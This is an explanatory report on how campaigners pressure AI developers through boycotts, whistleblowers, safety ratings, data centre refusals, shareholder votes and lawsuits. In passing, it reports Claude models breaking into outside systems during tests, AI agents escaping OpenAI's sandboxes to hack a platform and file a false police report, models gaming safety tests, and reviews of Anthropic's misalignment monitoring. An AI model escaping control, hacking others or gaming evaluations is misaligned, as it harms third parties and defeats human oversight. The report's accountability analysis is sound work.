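A subscriber on a $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year. If QuitGPT's estimate of 200,000 cancellations is right, and all of those people had this plan and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose $48 million. OpenAI is privately owned and doesn't publish regular accounts, but with an illustrative revenue of $30 billion a year, the loss would be 0.16 per cent of revenue. Even if all 4.5 million people who joined the campaign had cancelled such a plan, the loss would be $1.08 billion, or 3.6 per cent.

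The true loss from 200,000 cancellations may be smaller, because many subscribers would have left anyway. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites PNC Bank card data showing that the average AI subscription lasts seven months. At $20 a month for seven months, the cancellations would cost $28 million.

These sums may understate the boycott's leverage, because a company that loses money and depends on investors may care about a loss that a profitable one would ignore. Bregman called OpenAI "genuinely fragile" because it was spending about three dollars for every dollar it earned and depended on investors' confidence in its growth. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026. Its finance chief had warned that without faster growth it might not be able to pay for future computing contracts, according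 to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). However, OpenAI had already missed its target for weekly users at the end of 2025, before the Pentagon dispute.

Free users are becoming more valuable to OpenAI too. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the number of ads shown grew more than sevenfold between March and May. As that business grows, OpenAI will lose some advertising revenue when a free user leaves.

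### Business and public buyers

Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions provided about 75 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 per cent at the start of 2026. They provide about 20 per cent of Anthropic's. A consumer boycott would therefore hurt Anthropic much less than OpenAI, and OpenAI is becoming less vulnerable to one as it sells more to businesses.

Business customers leave less often. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a survey in which companies that sell software to other businesses kept a median of 91 per cent of their existing customers' revenue in 2025, though the share of customers who stayed may differ. A company that changes its AI provider may have to retrain employees and check the new product's security, so it usually switches only for a better or cheaper product. OpenAI missed its sales targets, reportedly because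 Anthropic had gained ground in coding and business software (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

Campaigners may do better with institutions that answer to students or voters than with individual subscribers. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an AI contract worth over $1 million a year. About 4,200 people paying $20 a month would bring in the same revenue, but the campaigners need to persuade only one institution. Unlike an individual subscriber, a university can also negotiate, making its business conditional on changes in the developer's conduct. American universities did this with Russell Athletic when they ended and later restored their deals with the company.

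But the largest public buyers may want the opposite of what campaigners want. OpenAI's Pentagon contract of June 2025 was worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). That is about what 833,000 people pay in a year for a $20-a-month plan. The American government can also threaten a developer's business with other customers. Its supply-chain label put Anthropic's business with every military contractor at risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon put more pressure on AI developers than any other customer did, and it wanted fewer limits on how it could use their models.

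## Leverage through information, whistleblowers and public ratings

Users could object to OpenAI's Pentagon contract because the company had published its main terms. But AI developers keep private much of what critics want to know, such as how a model behaved in an unpublished test or whether managers overruled a safety team. For this information, outsiders depend on employees who speak up, researchers who grade the companies on what they can find out, and reviewers whom the companies choose to let in. Exposure has changed companies' employment contracts, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they build or release models.

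### How a fact turns into a cost

For a hidden fact to give campaigners leverage, four things have to happen:

1. Someone learns something that the company would rather hide.
2. That person can prove it, usually with documents.
3. They pass it on, despite their contract and the risk to their career.
4. It reaches an audience that can impose a cost on the company and is willing to do so.

The leaked tobacco documents got through all four steps, but most secrets probably don't. If each step worked half the time, independently of the others, only one secret in sixteen would have any consequences for the company.

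With AI, even the first step is hard, because the company itself may not know what its models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and the affected organisations could have discovered these incidents.

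Sometimes a customer has information that the developer lacks. The Washington Post reported a link between Anthropic's technology and an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed around 120 girls. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei conceded he didn't know how the military had used the system.

It is also difficult to prove that a system is dangerous. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that the model learned to game the test during training. An employee could therefore leak a complete set of results, and experts could still disagree about what they meant. A contract is much easier to use as evidence because anyone can read it.

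### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

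This was a real change in conduct, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have made it so quickly without the leak. The documents left little to dispute, and the people most offended were researchers whom OpenAI wanted to hire or keep. But the change was also easy to make, because OpenAI lost only a way of silencing former staff and didn't have to change its models.

The effect on other companies was weaker. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all AI developers to stop using such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. DeepMind still had a lifetime clause more than two years later.

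### DeepMind's lifetime clause

When Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military contracts in October 2026, she made public the DeepMind clause that bars staff from sharing negative opinions about the company for life. Steinhorn reports that she looked into other frontier labs' contracts and found none as restrictive. OpenAI had presented its terms to employees as they left, whereas DeepMind put them in the employment contract.

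In early November, after DeepMind staff challenged the clause, Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). It also said that it did not apply the restriction to former employees. The researchers still wanted the old contracts changed (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026)). By 1 December the company was considering amending those too, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity might also have made managers more cautious about the union drive.

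An amendment would be worth much more than an assurance that Google doesn't enforce the clause. A researcher who wants to criticise Gemini in 2036 can't know who will be running Google by then, and may decide it's safer to keep quiet. The clause can deter criticism in this way even if Google never sues anybody.

Some companies do enforce these agreements. In 2025 Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who had written a critical memoir, and won an order that stopped her from promoting it. The book became a bestseller anyway, but few engineers can expect that much attention.

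### What whistleblower laws protect

Two laws now offer some protection to people who report dangers at AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
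| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act and of some other EU laws |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Their employer or a public authority; the public only under certain conditions |

California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. But an engineer outside the safety team, or anyone whose concern is surveillance, has to rely for protection on older employment laws, which mainly cover people who report illegal conduct. The act doesn't protect anyone for going to a journalist.

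The European rules cover more people but only help if the company has broken the law. They protect someone who goes public mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, though such systems have provoked many of the recent staff protests. And most of the people who know how frontier models work are in California or London, outside the EU.

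British law gives DeepMind's staff some protection. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer can't use a contract to prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety, so DeepMind's clause couldn't lawfully stop a researcher from reporting such a danger to the right authority. It is much less clear that a researcher could safely tell a newspaper that a lawful military contract was immoral, which is closer to what Liguori wanted to say.

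### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Public ratings don't depend on leaks. The best known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), comes out twice a year and aims to put "reputational pressure" on companies by making their safety practices easy to compare.

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the nine companies it assessed. Seven volunteer experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, considered 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. The institute then averaged their scores. The experts decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

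| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F |

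The top three companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling much more capable systems.

Small changes in the overall grade mean very little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven experts had scored it a third of a grade higher overall, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+.

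### Whether the grades changed anything

Meta is the most promising case of the index influencing a company, since it was the only one whose grade went up. It published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. But the Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the law seems at least as likely as the index to explain Meta's change. The institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper.

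The grades look better over a longer period. In the first edition, in 2024, Meta got an F, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+. But the experts and indicators have changed since then, and new laws have arrived.

The evidence is stronger that the ratings failed to prevent a retreat. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the industry's voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic still came first in the ratings. A ranking rewards a company for being better than its rivals, so the leader can lower its standards and stay first if its rivals' standards are lower still.

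The index might have more effect if someone made spending depend on its grades. For example, a university could refuse to buy from any company graded below C, which would currently leave it with three suppliers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company can show an outside reviewer evidence that the index's experts can't see. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. METR reviewed that argument in October.

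The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

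The company decides how much a reviewer sees, and the amount varies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material, which was more than the October reviewers had a year later.

Access then improved a great deal. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It gave up its veto over what METR publishes but can still redact certain kinds of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

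The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, a capability level that Anthropic itself had chosen as a sign of growing danger.

In a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, and some safety campaigners would agree with it, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Cotra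 thinks this is a poor way to develop safety standards. An accountant can check a company's books in private because everyone knows the accounting rules, while researchers on AI risk are still trying to work out what the rules should be.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to step aside. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

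METR's published criticism suggests this dependence hasn't made it timid so far. Its work has also had some practical results. Anthropic might never have found its fourth security incident if it hadn't had to prepare transcripts for METR. In May METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the update. These results improve what Anthropic knows and says, but METR has no power to delay a model.

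### When companies publish their own risks

Exposure usually hurts a company by showing that it hid something, so it may not hurt a company that has already disclosed the problem itself. In the limitations section of its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, so a campaigner who quotes that section reveals nothing new.

Amodei even welcomed criticism in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who had listed Anthropic's failings. He wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin's list included a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the break-ins on a misconfiguration and played down any problem with the model's goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that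 the company could have handled it better. He defended its weaker pause commitments as necessary flexibility. Criticism seems to have done more to correct Anthropic's statements than to change its policy.

The objection also applies to only a few companies. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral share very little about their risks, so the public could still learn a lot from a leak at one of them.

Courts and regulators can use a disclosure even when it no longer shocks anyone. A person suing for negligence generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a company report describing that danger would be strong evidence. Leaks can also start official inquiries. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal research to the US securities regulator and the press. Within weeks, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation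 into Instagram's effects on young people, and in 2023 dozens of states sued Meta.

AI developers now face officials with similar powers. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, and modelled their case on one that New Mexico had brought against Meta (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The attorneys general can demand internal documents even if no employee has leaked any.

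This use of disclosures could also make companies less open. A developer that expects its risk report to be used against it in court has good reason to write a vaguer one, unless the law specifies what the report must contain.

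## Leverage through data centre sites and investors

Whatever campaigners learn about a model, they can oppose the data centres it runs in and press the investors who pay for the buildings and chips. American towns have become quite good at refusing data centres. Shareholders have achieved much less, because founders control most of the votes at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Anthropic, and most other investors have not supported resolutions on AI.

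### Who can refuse a data centre

A data centre is a warehouse of computers, and a large one built for AI can use as much electricity as a city. The details vary by country, but a builder usually needs most of the following:

| What the builder needs | Who can refuse it | Common way round |
|---|---|---|
| Land zoned for the purpose | Town or county council, sometimes voters | Another town |
| A connection to the grid | Utility, network operator or regulator | Generators on the site |
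| Water for cooling | Water supplier or licensing authority | A design that uses less water |
| A permit for generator exhaust | Environmental or health agency | Fewer or cleaner generators |
| Tax breaks | State or local government | Paying the full tax |

Opponents of a data centre get several chances to challenge it because different bodies make the decisions, and a developer that works around one refusal may need another approval to do so. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines because it wanted power sooner than the grid could supply it. The turbines needed an air permit, and in July 2025 the county health department granted one for 15 of them over residents' objections.

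The company applying to build a data centre often isn't the AI developer that will use it. Cloud companies and specialist builders put up many of the sites and lease out the computing capacity. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Residents may therefore be opposing a builder without knowing whose models will run at the site.

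### The votes of 3 November 2026

*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 American states that day. Voters went against the industry in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures against data centres that passed and 13 in their favour that failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

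Some of these results matter much more than others. Five places banned data centres outright and twelve adopted partial bans, some of which cover only large sites. Three towns in Maine adopted moratoriums lasting only six months. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force, and four concerned separate pieces of land in one Ohio town.

The measures are also a poor guide to national opinion because they came from places where the issue was already contentious. Ohio had 21 of the 41, according to Trapnell's (2026) *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Polls suggest that opposition is widespread but less lopsided. TechRadar puts national opposition to having AI data centres built locally at 59 per cent (*59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*), and Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new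 construction.

Requiring voter approval may give residents more bargaining power than a ban, because a builder who needs their votes has a reason to offer them something. A ban will probably just lead the builder to go elsewhere. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

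### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely cited figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* report found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reported that there were 833 opposition groups in 49 states by then. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

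These totals combine blocked and delayed projects, so a $2 billion data centre that opens three months late adds as much as one that is never built. Some projects might also have failed even without opposition, because builders announce more sites than they finish.

But even a delay can be expensive. A builder who has borrowed $1 billion at 8 per cent pays $40 million in interest during a six-month moratorium, and the AI developer waiting for the computers may fall behind a rival.

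### Refusals in the Netherlands, Chile and Ireland

Meta planned to build the largest data centre in the Netherlands on farmland at Zeewolde, and the town council approved it in December 2021. A local party that opposed it won the council election three months later. The Dutch Senate pressed the national government, which owned part of the land, to delay the project. Meta abandoned the plan in July 2022.

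In Cerrillos, a part of Santiago, Chile, residents objected to a Google data centre that would have used large amounts of groundwater during a long drought. In early 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit and required a new assessment that accounted for climate change. Google later said it would start again with an air-cooled design. This was a real concession to the residents, although air cooling usually needs more electricity.

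Data centres were using about a fifth of Ireland's electricity by 2023, and the grid operator had largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin. Environmental groups had called for limits, but fear of power shortages probably mattered more.

Opponents in these countries show little sign of having acted together. Groups do learn from one another, and Data Center Watch describes an "opposition playbook" that has spread through American communities. But making a joint demand is much harder than sharing tactics. For example, residents in several countries could refuse permission until Google agreed to use no more groundwater per unit of computing than it does at its best site, but they would have to keep refusing even after Google offered one of their towns a good deal.

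### Whether construction slows or moves

A city can refuse to supply a data centre with water without preventing its construction. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needed much less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity agreement that December.

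Technology companies have kept increasing their spending during the protests. Alphabet's capital expenditure grew by 74 per cent in 2025 to $91.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and the four largest American technology companies planned to spend far more on AI in 2026 than in 2025. Local refusals are therefore unlikely to have stopped the overall expansion, although spending might have risen even faster without them.

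A single data centre site is fairly easy to replace, because the United States has more than 19,000 municipalities and a builder needs only one to agree. Replacing every site in a state with a strong grid would be very hard, because few places have enough spare electricity. State legislators introduced more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, including proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a statewide moratorium, according to Data Center Watch.

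Developers can also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners have planned a very large campus in Abu Dhabi, where residents won't get to vote on it. But developers that move abroad face other obstacles, including American export controls on advanced chips, so a statewide ban can still hurt them.

### What residents want

According to Trapnell, voters worried about data centres' electricity, water and land use, their noise, and the pressure they put on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concerns about local control and the speed of the AI build-out.

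A company can meet most of these demands without changing its models, by paying for its own power lines, recycling its cooling water and installing quieter fans. These changes help people outside the bargain, which many licence fees would not do, but they don't make the models safer. Local officials also usually have to base planning decisions on the effects of the building. An American zoning board that rejected a site because the tenant had skipped a safety test would probably lose in court.

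Campaigners who want AI development to slow down benefit whenever residents delay a data centre, whatever the residents' reasons, so the two groups are natural allies for a while. But residents who get lower bills and a new school have little reason to keep fighting, and the campaigners would then have no power to block the project themselves.

### What shareholders can do

Investors can put pressure on a company by selling its shares, but this doesn't directly take money from the company, because another investor buys them. A lower share price does make it more expensive for the company to raise money later and to pay staff in shares. This matters less for companies with plenty of cash. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion in 2025, enough to cover all its capital expenditure without raising money from investors.

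Shareholders can also propose a resolution, as campaigners did at the American oil companies in Ecuador. Under federal rules adopted in 2020, someone can file one after holding $25,000 of shares for a year or $2,000 for three years. Shareholders usually use resolutions to ask for a report or a policy, and the board can refuse even if most shareholders vote in favour.

Companies can also keep resolutions off the ballot more easily than before. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) explains that the American securities regulator stopped reviewing most requests to exclude resolutions. In 2025 the regulator's staff accepted only five of Amazon's twelve requests. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven resolutions, and none reached a vote.

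At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can defeat any shareholder resolution. Alphabet's 836 million Class B shares, held almost entirely by insiders, carry ten votes each, so they make up 6.9 per cent of all shares but 58.9 per cent of the votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control more than half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta.

### How resolutions on AI have done

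No resolution on AI at Alphabet or Meta came close to passing in 2025 or 2026. These are some of the results:

| Subject of the resolution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Alphabet: human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | no vote |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | no vote | 9.3% |
| Alphabet: handling of users' and cloud customers' data | no vote | 6.0% |
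| Alphabet: formal AI oversight by the audit committee | no vote | 3.7% |
| Meta: oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The figure for advertising comes from PRI, an investor network that records shareholder votes, and the others come from Glass Lewis and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

Founder control makes support among other shareholders look smaller than it was. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates them by assuming that every Class B vote followed the board's recommendation. The resolution on AI data got 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 12 per cent. On that assumption, excluding the 8.36 billion Class B votes raises its share to 38 per cent of about 4.01 billion.

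So the resolution would have failed even if every share had carried one vote. Calculated the same way, 96 per cent of outside votes supported giving all shares equal votes. Outside investors were willing to oppose the founders, but most didn't want what the AI resolutions proposed.

Microsoft has no special class of founder shares, so it offers a rough comparison with Alphabet and Meta. In December 2024, about 36 per cent of votes at Microsoft supported a resolution on AI data from the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind similar resolutions at the other two companies. The resolution failed, as did a human rights resolution at Microsoft that Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a year later.

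The Norwegian fund then backed a shareholder resolution at Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. The resolution asked for a report on whether gaps in the company's oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance or targeting, and cited Project Nimbus, the Israeli contract that Google staff had opposed. More than 40 investors supported it. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company. The resolution got 6 per cent of the votes, or an estimated 18.5 per cent excluding Class B shares.

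Shareholder support for AI resolutions has also been falling. Glass Lewis calculates that those at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta got an average of 21.4 per cent in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. The highest result in 2026 was 18.4 per cent, for a resolution on how data centres and AI would affect Amazon's climate targets. This fits what happened in Ecuador, where shareholders had more success when local communities were already costing the company money.

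Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, and the committee met once that year. Alphabet's directors cited it when they opposed the resolution on AI oversight. The timing doesn't show that shareholders caused Alphabet to create the committee, which is a small concession in any case.

### What private pressure from investors achieved

Investors can also ask for changes in private. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large companies, has run an international coalition on ethical AI since 2022. By late 2025 the coalition included 64 investors, who together managed $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups.

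The investor coalition began with an easy demand, asking 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Within about a year and a half, 19 had done so, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Some companies privately confirmed that the investors had prompted them or made them act sooner. Others might have published principles anyway, because ChatGPT had just made AI a major public issue and the EU was preparing its AI Act.

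In 2024 the coalition started asking how companies put their principles into practice, which was harder. Among the 200 companies the alliance assesses, the number with principles rose from 52 to 71 in a year, and the number with an internal body overseeing AI ethics rose from 19 to 41. But the share of published principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60 to 53 per cent, and companies rarely explained how they assessed their AI's effects on those rights.

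The companies that matter most for frontier AI were the least willing to talk. Of the 76 companies the coalition approached, 52 replied and 31 agreed to a meeting. Microsoft was the only one of the largest technology companies to take an active part, while Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia did not. Even a frontier developer that adopted such principles might not keep them, since Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons after seven years.

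### What Anthropic's listing changed

Until November 2026, the public couldn't buy shares directly in either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders then sold 1.127 billion shares on the Nasdaq exchange at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Those totals include the extra shares that Anthropic's banks had an option to buy. A private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion.

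The listing gave outsiders much more information. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts and describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the development of frontier AI on its own. Campaigners can cite this when they argue about the company's safety commitments. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so it doesn't generally require the company to publish a worrying test result that wouldn't matter to them.

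The listing gave outsiders very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what:

- The seven founders hold a single Class F share through a joint company. It has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters.
- The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9 per cent, however many of them there are.
- Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes.
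- A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and that the founders' share is enough to elect the other three. The trustees choose their own successors, so campaigners can try to persuade them but can't vote them out. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

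Anthropic's public shareholders might have more say later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share votes in line with the public's shares if the founders can't reach a majority, and that it disappears if their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce that duty if they hold at least $2 million of its stock. A pension fund or a few wealthy campaigners could afford that stake, but courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they balance these interests.

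Anthropic can now raise money easily, though it needs a great deal. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and Mowshowitz reports that it already had $131 billion. If its revenue falls short of expectations, it may have to raise more, which would give investors more leverage.

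But some of the investors most likely to step in are suppliers that profit when Anthropic grows. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all bought shares in the private sale, and all sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Campaigners who want investors to stop financing frontier AI would have to persuade these companies to stop funding a customer.

Someone who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day of trading will have held them long enough to file a shareholder resolution in November 2027. The founders can defeat the resolution with their single share if they agree to oppose it.

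## Leverage through courts, regulators and treaties

A judge can order an AI developer to stop building models, and in November 2026 four American nonprofits asked a California court for such an order against five developers. So far, campaigners have achieved more through officials who already had authority over a company. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to keep its nonprofit parent in charge of safety decisions. The European Union has passed binding rules for the most capable models, but international agreements on AI have mostly produced promises.

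### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Stigler's objection has little force here, because the groups want an order that would protect outsiders rather than a share of the companies' revenue.

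They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite the name, a plaintiff doesn't have to be a competitor, and a court can treat a breach of some other law as an unlawful practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
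- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means interference with the health or comfort of a whole community.

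Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's protected environments and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI took days to notice. Other examples include access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

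### How the companies might defend themselves

The companies could first argue that the groups have no right to sue. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. ABC News reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the models could cause.

California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, a case that a doctors' association brought against an insurer. In a passage that GMSR quotes, the court said an organisation's spending counts if it was protecting a mission it already had and the money didn't go on the lawsuit. If one of the groups paid someone $60,000 to help parents deal with harmful chatbots, that could count, but paying a lawyer the same sum to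 prepare this case would not. The companies can also dispute whether each of them caused any of the spending.

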